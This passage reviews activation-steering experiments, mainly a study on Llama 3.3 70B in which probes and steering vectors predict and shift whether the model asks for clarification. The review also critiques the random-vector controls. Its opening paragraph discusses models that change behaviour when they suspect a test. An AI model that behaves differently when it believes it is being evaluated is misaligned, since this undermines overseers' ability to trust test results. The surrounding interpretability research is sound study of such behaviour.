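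A change in behaviour after subtraction can also be hard to interpret. If the model misbehaves more often, it might have stopped suspecting a test, or subtracting the vector might have made it less cautious in general. A random-vector control would not separate these two explanations, because a vector for evaluation awareness could overlap with one for caution. It would help to check whether the model also becomes more careless in situations that nobody would mistake for a test.

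### An outside test on Llama 3.3 70B

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, compared the responses of six frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5, and then used Llama 3.3 70B for the injection experiment. The weights of four of the others are private. (Much of the study uses "steering" to mean pressure in the prompt, but the results below all concern vectors.)

The test used 100 requests with a mildly inappropriate premise, such as a request for a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. Llama asked for clarification on 42 of them and answered the other 58. Jalal-Kamali wanted to know whether the model's hidden state determined which response it would give before it wrote anything.

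A linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the response with up to 87% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Part of this accuracy came from some requests being more ambiguous than others, since the same kind of probe reached 72% on the hidden states of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had not written any of the responses. The larger model's hidden states therefore seem to contain further information about what it will do, although they may just represent the request in more detail.

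Jalal-Kamali then split the requests in half, using one half to compute a difference-of-means vector at layer 40 of 80, scaled to length one, and the other half as test prompts. Jalal-Kamali added the vector at every token and used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, to remove the randomness of sampling, so any difference in output had to come from the vector. A panel of models judged whether each response asked for clarification.

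| Steering strength | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Asked for clarification | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

The study summarises this as a rise from 0% to 86%, but that compares the strongest subtraction with the strongest addition. Compared with no steering, adding the vector raised the figure by 46 points and subtracting it lowered the figure by 40. At the largest strengths, the scaled vector's norm was about that of a typical hidden state at that layer (12.1), yet the responses remained fluent and relevant.

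The run at strength zero also served as a check on the set-up. Llama's original responses came from a commercial hosting service, while the injection used a local copy of the model. The two copies' responses received the same label on 48 of the 50 test requests, so the difference in software hardly mattered.

Jalal-Kamali did not test adding a random vector. The steady rise across seven strengths partly makes up for this, as the opposite effects of adding and subtracting did in the emotion study. It would still be useful to know how a random vector with the same norm as the hidden state affects this behaviour.

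The study did use a random direction as a control for removal. Removing the fitted direction at every layer reduced the number of clarifying questions from 21 of 50 to 9, and from 23 to 5 when the two halves swapped roles. Removing a random direction instead left the number at 19 and 23, respectively. The directions fitted on the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so the result does not depend on one favorable split.

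This random control is weaker than it looks. The two directions have the same length, but removing a direction changes a hidden state only by the state's component along it. For a random direction among 8,192 dimensions, that component is typically about 1% of the state's length, and for the fitted direction it is probably much larger. Removing the random direction did still change the wording of most responses. A fairer control would remove a direction along which the hidden states have components as large as those along the fitted direction. The study's code and data and Llama's weights are public, so another group could run that control and also test adding a random vector, which the study did not do.
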